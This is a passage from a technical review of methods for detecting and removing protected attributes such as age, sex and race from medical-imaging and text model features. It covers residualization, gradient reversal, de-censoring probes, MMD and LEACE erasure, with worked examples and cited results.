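The contrast with effusion makes this result seem stronger than it is. The correlation has the sign expected of a shortcut and is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a detection in the original effusion data. The experiment does show that age encoding explains little of a very large difference in performance. Removing age from this model would probably leave most of that difference.

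### Weaknesses of the correlation

Shortcut testing depends on measuring fairness accurately in every network. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness metrics are noisy estimates from finite samples, but researchers usually report them as single numbers. With 100 sick patients in a group and a detection rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Noise of that size can hide a real correlation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that small subgroups could make their results misleading, and suggest that future versions of the test account for the uncertainty.

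Changing the gradient scale must also change the encoding consistently and over a wide range. In simulations where the attribute and the outcome were about equally easy to detect, the amount of encoding varied greatly with the random seed. An auditor should therefore confirm that the intervention worked before interpreting the correlation.

A network can also become fairer on this measure by becoming less accurate, since one that flagged patients at random would have a separation score of 0. In the original effusion data, the networks with less age information were also less accurate overall, which may account for part of the −0.224. Discarding networks with an AUROC below 0.8 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues' definition requires that a shortcut bring no considerable gain in performance, but the correlation covers only the effect on fairness, so the user has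 to judge performance separately, using a plot of AUROC against fairness.

The method doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is either. It detects one in a training setup, meaning a family of related networks. The network a hospital plans to deploy may rely on age more or less than the family does.

### Removing the attribute's linear signal

Kim and colleagues avoided retraining the encoder. Their test, residualization, has four steps:

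1. Fit a linear regression that predicts every number in Z from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted values, leaving the residual features.
3. Train a new linear disease head on the residual features, with the same settings as the original head.
4. Subtract the new head's AUROC from the original head's. The difference is the loss.

For a binary attribute such as sex, the regression predicts roughly the average for each group. If a feature averages 0.6 in men and 0.2 in women, a man's value of 0.7 and a woman's value of 0.3 both become 0.1 after the group average is subtracted.

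The team applied this to all 1,440 combinations of 24 attributes, 10 chest X-ray findings and six frozen encoders. Four of the attributes were demographic (age, sex, race and body-mass index), and the other 20 were illnesses or risk factors taken from hospital billing codes. The table shows six of the attributes, with losses averaged over all findings and encoders.

| Attribute | Probe performance | Association with findings | Loss of AUROC |
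|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Age | 56% of variation | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.09 | Below 0.001 |

Probes recovered sex better than any other yes/no attribute in the table, yet removing it hardly reduced performance. Heart failure was harder to recover, but removing it reduced performance the most. The sex result also serves as an informal control, like Elazar and colleagues' random directions, because if removing any single direction seriously reduced performance, removing sex would have reduced it noticeably too.

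The third column is based on odds ratios. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with heart failure have fluid in the lungs, compared with 30 of 100 patients without it. The odds are 1.5 and 0.43, so the odds ratio is 3.5. Kim and colleagues took the logarithm and ignored its sign, so an attribute that divides the odds of a finding by 3.5 counts the same as one that multiplies them by 3.5. This measure accounted for 50.6% of the variation in the losses. Among yes/no attributes, adding probe performance explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The attributes also ranked in almost the same order for all six encoders, which suggests that the losses depend more on the patients and their labels than on the encoder.

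Odds ratios are still only a rough guide. Age and race have nearly the same average association with the findings, but removing age reduced performance eight times as much. Kim and colleagues explain that the association for race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from other illnesses correlated with race. A formula fitted to nine findings predicted the performance losses for the tenth better than a simple average in only six of ten cases. Kim and colleagues recommend that hospitals calculate odds ratios for their own patients and use them to decide which attributes to examine first.

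Heart failure's position at the top of the table also needs careful interpretation. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, and both are among the ten findings. Subtracting everything linearly related to heart failure therefore removes part of what the disease head is supposed to detect. For this reason, Kim and colleagues call the loss a measure of association and do not claim that the head relies on heart failure itself.

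### The racial gaps that removal did not explain

Kim and colleagues also measured the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. It averaged 0.069 across nine encoders, at least 30 times the loss from removing race. In the six encoders used for the removal tests, they subtracted race, two heart conditions (heart failure and atrial fibrillation), or all three:

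| Attributes removed | Average racial gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart conditions | 0.079 |
| Race and heart conditions | 0.079 |

They conclude that the gap doesn't come from racial information that linear methods can remove, and that it probably reflects differences between groups in how often the findings occur and how they look.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because residualizing on race shifts the features of everyone in a racial group by the same amount. A linear head with fixed weights would then shift all of that group's scores by the same constant, which would leave the order of patients within the group and the group's AUROC unchanged. Only retraining the head can change the AUROC, so a change close to zero was likely whether or not the original head used race.

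A shift of this kind can still change who gets flagged, because it moves a whole group's scores relative to the threshold. Askari and Golnari measured errors at a shared threshold and got a different result. After they erased linear information about age, sex and race from BiomedCLIP's features, the gap in missed disease between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for that change included zero. Their disease heads were small neural networks, which may also help explain why the studies differ.

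Part of the 0.069 gap may be noise, because the difference between the best and worst of four groups can never be negative, so random error alone makes it positive. When Kim and colleagues averaged each group's AUROC over all the findings, the groups ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. No racial group did consistently much worse than the others. If the gap comes from small samples, removing race information could not eliminate it, whatever the method.

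### Nonlinear use and retrained heads

Residualization measures only linear use of the attribute. If a feature is 0 in one group and −1 or +1 equally often in the other, as in the earlier example, both groups have a mean of 0, so there is nothing to subtract. But a head that flags everyone above 0.5 would flag half of the second group and nobody in the first. Its decisions depend on group membership, even though the head is linear and the test would show no loss.

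Kim and colleagues tested for nonlinear use by repeating the removal for five attributes with a method that can also delete nonlinear patterns. Removing heart failure or age still caused the largest losses, and removing sex or race caused the smallest, about a fifth of the loss for heart failure. Linear removal had therefore ranked the attributes correctly, but it had mostly missed the small loss for sex and race.

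Retraining the head can also hide the original head's use of the attribute. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's output layer unchanged, so their test measured whether that layer used the property. Kim and colleagues trained a new head after each removal, which measures whether a head can predict the target without the attribute. For example, the original head might rely on a feature that tracks both sex and heart size. After that feature is removed, a new head could give more weight to other signs of heart size, and the AUROC would barely fall even though the original head had used sex.

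Decisions can change even when AUROC does not, as the lower effusion scores for Black patients in Glocker and colleagues' joint network showed. A removal test that also compared individual scores, or error rates at a fixed threshold, could detect use of the attribute that does not affect overall ranking.

### When the attribute is a real cause of disease

A drop in accuracy after removing age is also ambiguous, because it can have either of two causes. Sharma distinguishes a shortcut, in which the head uses age because age predicts the diagnosis in the dataset, from an overlap, in which the disease changes the image in the same way that ageing does. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

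To separate them, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis, so the loss from a shortcut should disappear while the loss from an overlap should remain. He repeated the matching 20 times and subtracted the loss caused by removing age and sex labels that he had shuffled between patients. This control mattered because, in an early layer of one encoder, removing the real labels lowered AUROC by 0.023 and removing shuffled ones lowered it by 0.024.

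Before matching, removing age and sex reduced the AUROC in all 12 combinations of encoder and disease, by as much as 0.09 for glaucoma in the small PAPILA dataset. After matching, no loss exceeded the 0.005 that the test can reliably detect. For cardiomegaly, matching on age alone left a small loss that looked like an overlap, and matching on sex as well eliminated it. (PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex.)

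Sharma concludes that every loss is best explained as a shortcut, but the retraining problem could have made the test miss small overlaps. When he artificially made diseased eyes look older by half a standard deviation, removing age and sex caused a loss of 0.125 before matching, but the test measured an overlap of only 0.007 because the new head had rebuilt much of the lost signal from other features.

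His use of "shortcut" also covers two different situations. In PAPILA, the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients because of how the researchers assembled the dataset, and a model that learned this difference could misjudge healthy older people elsewhere. But glaucoma really is more common in older people, and a model that learned the true difference in risk may be more accurate in an ordinary clinic. Matching removes both associations, so it can't distinguish between them. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, an attribute that improves the AUROC by 0.09 might not count as a shortcut. Determining which situation applies requires information from outside the dataset, such as how common the disease is at each age among the people the model will be used on.

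### Changing the image

Another approach is to change the patient's image instead of the network. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw each chest X-ray for both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, keeping the disease the same. They then counted how often the network's effusion decision changed. This method tests the exact network a hospital would use, can detect nonlinear use of age and sex, and needs no disease labels for the test patients.

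Ibrahim and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. An ordinary network changed its decision for 14.3% of the redrawn images. They trained another network on data without about 95% of the men with effusions and of the women without them, which made sex a strong clue to the diagnosis. That network changed its decision for 15.8% of the images, and one with a similarly strong age bias did so for 17.4%. The rate rose with bias, as it should, but severe biases added only a few points to an already high rate. The 14.3% could mean that even the ordinary network depends heavily on age and sex, or that the generator also alters other parts of the image. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their metrics depend on how realistic the generated images are.

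## Removing the attribute during training

If testing shows that a disease model depends on a patient's sex, its developers can retrain the encoder so that the features no longer reveal sex. The usual method is gradient reversal, which is joint training with a negative gradient scale. Researchers call the attribute head an adversary here because the encoder is trained to increase that head's loss.

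### The min-max objective

Let g be the encoder, h the disease head and a the adversary. Training looks for

min over g and h, max over a: L_Y − λL_A

where λ is a positive weight, equal to −s in the earlier update rule. The adversary affects only the second term, and maximising −λL_A means minimising L_A, so it learns to predict sex as well as it can. The encoder minimises the whole expression, which lowers the disease loss and raises the adversary's. The ideal end point is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing alone. The disease loss has to be there, because an encoder that returned the same features for everyone would defeat any adversary.

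If the adversary were always the best possible predictor of A from Z, its average cross-entropy would be H(A|Z), the uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known. This equals H(A) − I(Z;A), where I is mutual information. H(A) depends only on the data, so the encoder would in effect minimise L_Y + λI(Z;A). Gradient reversal would therefore penalise all the information about A that any probe could use, but with a weaker adversary it penalises only the information that adversary can use.

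### One training step

For example, a man has features (1, 1), a woman has features (1, −1), and both have an effusion. The first feature tracks fluid and the second tracks sex. The disease head has weights (1, 0), and the adversary, which predicts whether a patient is a man, has weights (0, 1). Both patients get a disease score of σ(1) = 0.73, and the adversary gives each patient's true sex a probability of 0.73. For simplicity, training moves the features directly instead of through the encoder's weights, and λ and the step size are both 1.

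1. The disease gradient at Z is (0.73 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.27, 0) for both patients, so their first feature rises from 1 to 1.27.
2. The adversary's gradient at Z is (0, −0.27) for the man and (0, 0.27) for the woman. Ordinary training would subtract these and move the two patients further apart. Reversal adds them, so the man's second feature falls from 1 to 0.73 and the woman's rises from −1 to −0.73.
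3. Both heads take an ordinary step, averaged over the two patients. Each head's nonzero weight rises from 1 to 1.27.

The disease score rises to 0.83. The probability the adversary assigns to the true sex falls only to 0.72, because the features move closer together while the adversary becomes more sensitive to them.

### From domain adaptation to fairness

Gradient reversal began as a method for domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled examples in one domain, such as film reviews, and then has to work on unlabelled examples in another, such as book reviews. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the reversal layer, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed the theory. The adversary predicts which domain each example comes from. If it can't predict this accurately,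 a head trained on film reviews is more likely to work on book reviews.

The layer already reverses the gradient, so the code should add the adversary's loss to the target loss, but it is easy to subtract it by mistake. The combined objective in Ganin and colleagues' paper has both a reversal layer and a minus sign. If the code follows it literally, the two cancel for the encoder, which is then trained to lower the adversary's loss, while the adversary is trained to give wrong answers. Their separate update rules are correct.

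Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the domain with a protected attribute. They also proved a bound on how much a classifier's rate of positive predictions can differ between two groups. It applies to any family of yes/no classifiers on Z, such as all linear ones, that contains the opposite of each of its members. If the family's best classifier for telling men from women labels 55% of men and 45% of women as men, no disease head from the same family can flag men and women at rates more than 10 percentage points apart. When the groups are equal in size, this maximum gap is 2a − 1, where a is the best classifier's accuracy. The bound holds only if the adversary's family includes the disease head's, so an adversary should be at least as flexible as the head.

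They tested the method on census records, predicting income without revealing gender, and on hospital records, predicting readmission without revealing whether the patient was white. Their loss also rewarded features from which a decoder could reconstruct the input. The method did better than an earlier one based on clustering across most of the trade-offs they tried between accuracy and demographic parity. Giving the adversary more weight narrowed the gap between groups up to a point, after which it made little difference.

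### What the adversary sees

An adversary that sees only Z promotes independence, because if Z reveals nothing about A, neither can any score computed from Z. But when the disease is more common in one group, this adversary also penalises the encoder for keeping information about the diagnosis. Even if Z recorded only the diagnosis, the adversary could guess the group better than chance, and its reversed gradient would push the encoder to represent the diagnosis less accurately. In that case, removing all information about A from Z necessarily lowers accuracy.

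Giving the adversary both Z and Y trains the encoder toward separation. If Z records only the diagnosis, it adds no information about A beyond what Y provides, so the best adversary ignores Z and the reversed gradient is zero. The encoder can therefore keep the diagnosis and is penalized only for conditional leakage, which an ideal adversary would measure as I(Z;A|Y). If that reaches zero, every score computed from Z satisfies separation. A linear adversary with Y as an extra input is too weak for this, for the same reason as the linear attack described earlier. Using a separate adversary for each diagnosis avoids the problem.

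Developers can also choose a fairness criterion by choosing the adversary's training data. An adversary trained only on sick patients targets equal true positive rates. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) connected definitions of fairness to the adversary's training data. They found that data balanced between groups worked much better than a random sample, and that even very small datasets made features fairer. The method would therefore suit a hospital that has recorded race for only some patients.

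Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its features, and showed that the framework can work with several definitions of fairness. This can make the decisions fairer, but Z can still encode the attribute. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, went back to giving the adversary the features, with adversarial objectives matched to particular group-fairness criteria.

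### When the adversary falls behind

The two-patient example goes wrong if training continues. In the table, the woman's second feature is always the negative of the man's, and the fresh probe is trained from scratch on the features at that step.

| Step | Man's second feature | Adversary's weight | Adversary's accuracy | Fresh probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
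| 1 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | −0.17 | 1.61 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | −1.08 | 1.52 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | −2.36 | 0.61 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | −2.85 | −1.29 | 100% | 100% |

At step 3 the man and the woman swap sides, and the adversary gets both wrong because it has not yet adjusted. The encoder then moves them further apart, since this still raises the adversary's loss. By the time the adversary has adjusted, sex is easier to read than it was at the start. Smaller steps don't solve this. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the sum of the squares of the feature and the weight stays constant, so the two values circle indefinitely. Real networks have other forces that can damp the cycle, but the example shows why an adversary's failure during training is poor evidence that the attribute has been removed.

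At step 6 the adversary has the opposite problem. It is 98% sure of each patient's sex, so its loss is almost flat and its reversed gradient is tiny. Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder gets weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes helped. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) adds damping to steady the encoder and adversary, but warns that a stronger adversary might still recover what a weak one missed.

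### A fresh attacker of the same design

In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were gender, age (under or over 35) and race, for which they used dialect as a proxy. They balanced every dataset, so guessing was right half the time and the target label carried no information about the attribute.

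During training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. By the bound above, an accuracy of 56% allows a 12-point difference between groups in how often a classifier flags them.

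| Target | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age.

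Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, where the encoder hides race in the training tweets but not in new ones, as the main cause. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers were right 58% to 64% of the time, so the information was still there in tweets the adversary had trained on.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested which part of the encoder leaked race. Their encoder passes word embeddings to a recurrent network that reads the words in order. They swapped these parts between an encoder that leaked race and one that leaked less. An attacker predicted race with 67.8% accuracy from the leaky recurrent network with the cleaner embeddings, and with 59.3% accuracy from the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent network, though the embeddings contributed too. Tweets that attackers consistently classified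 correctly contained rarer words, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updates rare words too seldom to remove their association with one group.

### Censoring and de-censoring

An encoder can make an attribute harder to read without discarding it. Song and Shmatikov tested this by "censoring" the networks in their overlearning experiments with an adversary, then attacking the features with a new network of the same architecture. Where the direct attack did poorly, they tried to reverse the censoring:

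1. Train a separate network to predict race from a set of labelled faces. Nothing has censored its features.
2. Train a small network, T, to convert the censored features of each face into the separate network's features for the same face.
3. Train the attack on T's output.

| Attribute | Guessing | Uncensored | Censored | De-censored | Target accuracy, before and after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
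| Race (faces) | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 90.4%, 90.2% |
| Scene type (photographs) | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% | 91.4%, 90.8% |
| Author (Yelp reviews) | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% | 57.8%, 56.8% |
| Author (tweets) | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 76.2%, 58.0% |
| Age band (medical records) | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 84.3%, 80.2% |

(The table omits identity in FaceScrub, because the published figures for it don't add up.)

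T receives only the censored features, so it can't add information about the person. The extra six points for race must come from information that was already in the features but that the direct attack missed. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the attribute has been removed, even when the attacking network is as powerful as the training adversary.

Giving the adversary more weight, to censor more strongly, made the attack more accurate on faces and Yelp reviews. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the adversary overpowering the rest of the training. They also tried censoring different layers of the FaceScrub gender classifier. At the highest weight, censoring the first layer cut gender accuracy by 45 percentage points. Censoring only the last layers reduced it by less than one point, but anyone with the whole network could still build an identity classifier on its earlier layers.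 This kind of training also can't remove an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data. The gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race revealed race, but an adversary would have had no differences in race to learn from.

### Stronger adversaries

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg tried making it larger, giving it more weight, and using several adversaries at once, each with a different random start. For sentiment and race, no larger adversary did better than the original one with 300 hidden units. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn sentiment. A weight of 5 also prevented it from learning sentiment, leaving accuracy on that task at 50%. Some of these changes helped more for gender and age, but no setting worked best in every case, and combining the changes brought no further gain.

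The results were worse on data in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group. The standard adversary cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%. Larger adversaries were less effective, leaving it between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. Sentiment accuracy may have fallen partly because race helped to predict sentiment in these data, and the model could no longer use it as a shortcut.

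### Penalties without an adversary

A fixed measure of distance between the groups' features can replace the adversary, which leaves nothing to fall behind. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2E[k(Z₀, Z₁)]

Here k measures how similar two people's features are. The first two terms average it over pairs from the same group, and the last averages it over pairs from different groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. Whether MMD detects a difference between the groups depends on k. In the earlier example, where Z is 0 in one group and −1 or +1 equally often in the other, k(z, z′) = zz′ gives an MMD of zero because it compares only the means. The bell-shaped k = e^(−(z−z′)²/2) gives MMD² = 0.35 and detects the difference.

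Another approach is to penalise mutual information through a variational encoder, which adds random noise to the features. If Z depends on A only through the input X, then

I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A)

Training can reduce how much information Z contains about A by penalizing the information Z retains about the input while rewarding a decoder for reconstructing the input from Z and A together. Because the decoder already receives A, storing A in Z does not improve the reconstruction. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) combines this kind of decoder with an adversary.

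Song and Shmatikov also tested the mutual-information penalty. It cut the attack's accuracy on scene type to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% for guessing, while target accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. De-censoring raised the attack's accuracy by less than a percentage point. For race, the attack was right 53.3% of the time, the same as with the adversary, but de-censoring raised this only to 54.3%. On the photographs in PIPA, however, removing information about the input lowered accuracy at recognising people from 77% to 30%.

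### Eight methods under test

The review by Cerrato and colleagues is the largest test of such methods. They compared eight methods on six datasets of personal records, including census, credit and criminal justice data. For each method, they trained models with the weight on the fairness loss ranging from 0 to 1, then tried to recover the attribute from the features using software that automatically searches for the best predictor. They fitted about 225,000 models and made 110,000 of these attempts to recover the attribute.

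The methods gave broadly similar trade-offs between accuracy and fair decisions, but their features differed greatly in how much they revealed about the protected attribute. For the four methods that added noise or rounded the features coarsely, the attacks approached chance at high fairness weights. For the other four, which included gradient reversal, the attacks stayed well above chance at many or all weights. On COMPAS, gradient reversal gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions, but its features revealed ethnicity.

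Cerrato and colleagues connect this to their theorem that layers mapping different inputs to different outputs preserve all the information about A. The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because gradient reversal also leaked in a version with layers the theorem doesn't cover. Comparisons between similar methods suggest that limiting how much detail the features can carry matters more than the choice of penalty. Of the eight methods, two used MMD, and of those two, attacks approached chance only on the one that also added noise. Two others rounded the features, one with added randomness and one without, and both did well.

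The researchers chose each model's settings with the fairness weight at zero, so they never tuned the adversary for removal, which put gradient reversal at a disadvantage. Where removal succeeded, the features may have become uninformative about everything, not just the attribute, because the weight on the target loss approaches 0 as the fairness weight approaches 1.

### Leaving the attribute in the features

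Other methods leave A in Z but try to prevent the model from using it. In 2020, Zeyu Wang and colleagues proposed one for image classifiers that gives each group its own head on a shared encoder. A probe will still find sex in Z, but sex doesn't vary among men, so it can't help the men's head tell sick men from healthy ones. Each head's constant accounts for any difference in prevalence. In use, the model can combine the heads' scores for every patient, so it doesn't need to know the patient's sex.

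Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested a closely related design on networks that outline objects. They shrank the outlines in the training labels for half of the women in a set of 30,000 face images. They then scored the networks by the area inside both the predicted and correct outlines, as a percentage of the area inside at least one of them. Their method gives each group its own scale and shift for every feature and then processes everyone with the settings learned for men, whose labels were accurate.

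| Training | Faces: score | Faces: gap | Skin lesions: score | Skin lesions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
| Adversary | 92.4 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 13.9 |
| MMD | 92.8 | 6.3 | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| Group settings | 96.8 | 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.7 |

On faces, hiding gender slightly widened the gap, because the gap came from faulty labels, and making men's and women's features alike doesn't correct them. On skin lesions, where the groups were lighter and darker skin, the adversary and MMD narrowed the gap, but less than group settings did. Using group settings requires knowing which group has the better labels. The researchers knew this for the faces because they had corrupted the other group's labels themselves.

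Developers can also use an attribute head to reweight the training examples. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) multiplies the target loss for each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the head gives to the person's true group. The head's gradient never reaches the encoder. With γ = 2, an example whose group is obvious (p = 0.9) has a weight of 0.01, and one whose group is unclear (p = 0.5) has a weight of 0.25. On tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg used for sentiment and race, the method reduced the typical difference in true positive rates between groups from 0.27 to 0.12 for a BERT model, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. Another version needs no race labels and reduces the weight of examples on which the model's success is easy to predict. It reduced the difference only to 0.24.

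### Recruitment and chest X-rays in 2026

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compares gradient reversal with the much simpler step of deleting names, pronouns and titles. The researchers used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography, and nine pretrained models that turn text into features. Each CV has a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would have to, and used the fair ones only for evaluation.

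A classifier identified gender from the original CVs with 97% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the text model. It was still 75% to 80% accurate after names, pronouns and titles were deleted. The table shows averages over the nine models. "Balance" is the number of candidates of the less common sex in the top 100 divided by the number of the more common sex, so 1 means equal numbers. "Found" is the share of the truly best 100 candidates who made the model's top 100, averaged over men and women, and "gap" is the difference in that share between men and women.

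| Biographies | Training | Balance | Found | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.28 | 67% | 54 |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 0.55 | 76% | 31 |
| Gendered words deleted | Ordinary | 0.75 | 74% | 16 |
| Gendered words deleted | Gradient reversal | 0.76 | 78% | 19 |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal improved the balance and narrowed the gap for all nine text models. Deleting the words worked better, and adding gradient reversal to that made little further difference to fairness, though the models found more of the best candidates. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements editing the text but can't replace it. Small differences between the last two rows mean little, since they depend on a few candidates near the bottom of the top 100. The study reports no new probe of the adversarially trained features, so the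 fairer rankings don't show how much gender information remained in those features.

*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap in its evidence. Its method divides each chest X-ray into patches, selects those that best match a text description of the finding, and applies an adversary to their features. The researchers tested it on the "no finding" label and measured equality of opportunity as the worst group's true positive rate divided by the best group's, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Across racial groups in MIMIC-CXR, the ratio was 0.68 for a standard network and 0.87 for Stride-Net, while accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.5%.

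Part of that improvement comes from a different encoder. An ordinary network with the same type of encoder as Stride-Net already had a ratio of 0.77 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.75 in CheXpert, where Stride-Net reached 0.80. The ratio of the worst group's accuracy to the best group's fell slightly in both datasets, from 0.94 to between 0.92 and 0.93. Rashid and colleagues added the patch selection and the adversary together, so their comparisons can't separate the effect of removing race from the effect of using more relevant parts of the image.

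The published loss may not remove race. It subtracts the adversary's loss even though the adversary already has gradient reversal, so the two sign changes cancel, as they do in the domain adaptation paper. It also adds the loss of an ordinary race classifier on the same features, which would strengthen the encoder's representation of race unless the code blocks that gradient. The code may handle both correctly, but only a new probe of the trained features could show whether race is harder to recover.

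## Removing the attribute from finished features

Hospitals often can't retrain the encoder they use. For example, the developers of the chest X-ray foundation model that Glocker and colleagues examined released only an interface that returns features. A hospital with full access may still use one encoder for dozens of tasks, and retraining it to hide sex for one of them would mean rechecking all the others. Erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and applies a fixed formula to the features it produces. Fitting the formula requires features with attribute labels, and the simplest versions need no adversary.

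Erasure also suits hospitals that share features instead of images, because they can erase an attribute from the features just before releasing them. He and colleagues note that sharing features is becoming more attractive, because features take up less space and the recipient does not have to run the encoder. Erasure protects only the released features, so anyone who obtains the X-rays can still run the encoder and compute the original features.

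### Iterative nullspace projection

An early method, iterative nullspace projection, comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). A linear classifier for sex gives each patient the score w·Z + b. Moving a patient's features in any direction perpendicular to w leaves that score unchanged, and those directions make up the nullspace of w. The projection

Z → Z − ((w·Z) / (w·w)) w

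removes the component along w, so this particular classifier can no longer tell anyone apart. But a new classifier can often find a different direction that still separates men from women. The method therefore trains another classifier on the projected features, projects again, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

The table shows four invented patients with two features each. The second feature measures fluid. The first feature equals the second in women and is 2 higher in men.

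| Patient | Original | One projection | Two projections | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Man 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Woman 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The first classifier has weights (1, −1), which give both men a score of 2 and both women a score of 0. After one projection, the men still average 1 on each feature and the women 0, so a cut-off at 1.5 classifies three of the four people correctly. The second projection removes the only direction left, which also removes the fluid measurement.

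Real features have hundreds of directions, so the damage is less drastic but still considerable. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used nullspace projection to remove words' parts of speech from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the 768 directions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. Their own method, shown in the last column of the table, deleted 17. This difference can change a study's conclusions. When they removed part of speech from one layer at a time, nullspace projection harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE harmed them most at layer 11.

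Repeated projection is also unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed gender from word embeddings with a single projection along the line between the two group means. Linear classifiers then predicted gender about as badly as after 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and the words kept more of their original neighbours.

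### Why equal group means are enough

One projection can suffice because equal group means guarantee linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal means are also necessary.

If men and women have the same average features, no linear predictor of sex can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss such as cross-entropy. A linear predictor's average output for men equals its output for a man with the men's average features, and the same holds for women. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that group's average output. The predictor's overall loss is therefore at least what it would be if every patient had their group's average features. When the two averages are equal, every patient would then get the same output, which amounts to a constant guess.

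For the converse, start from the best constant guess, which gives everyone a probability p of being a man, where p is the share of men. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is the average of (p − A)Z, which works out as

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean features of men and women. If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, so a small step in the opposite direction gives a linear predictor that beats the constant guess.

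### The LEACE formula

Many formulas can equalise the group means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the features least, measured by the average squared distance each patient moves, among all formulas that multiply Z by a matrix and add a constant. It is

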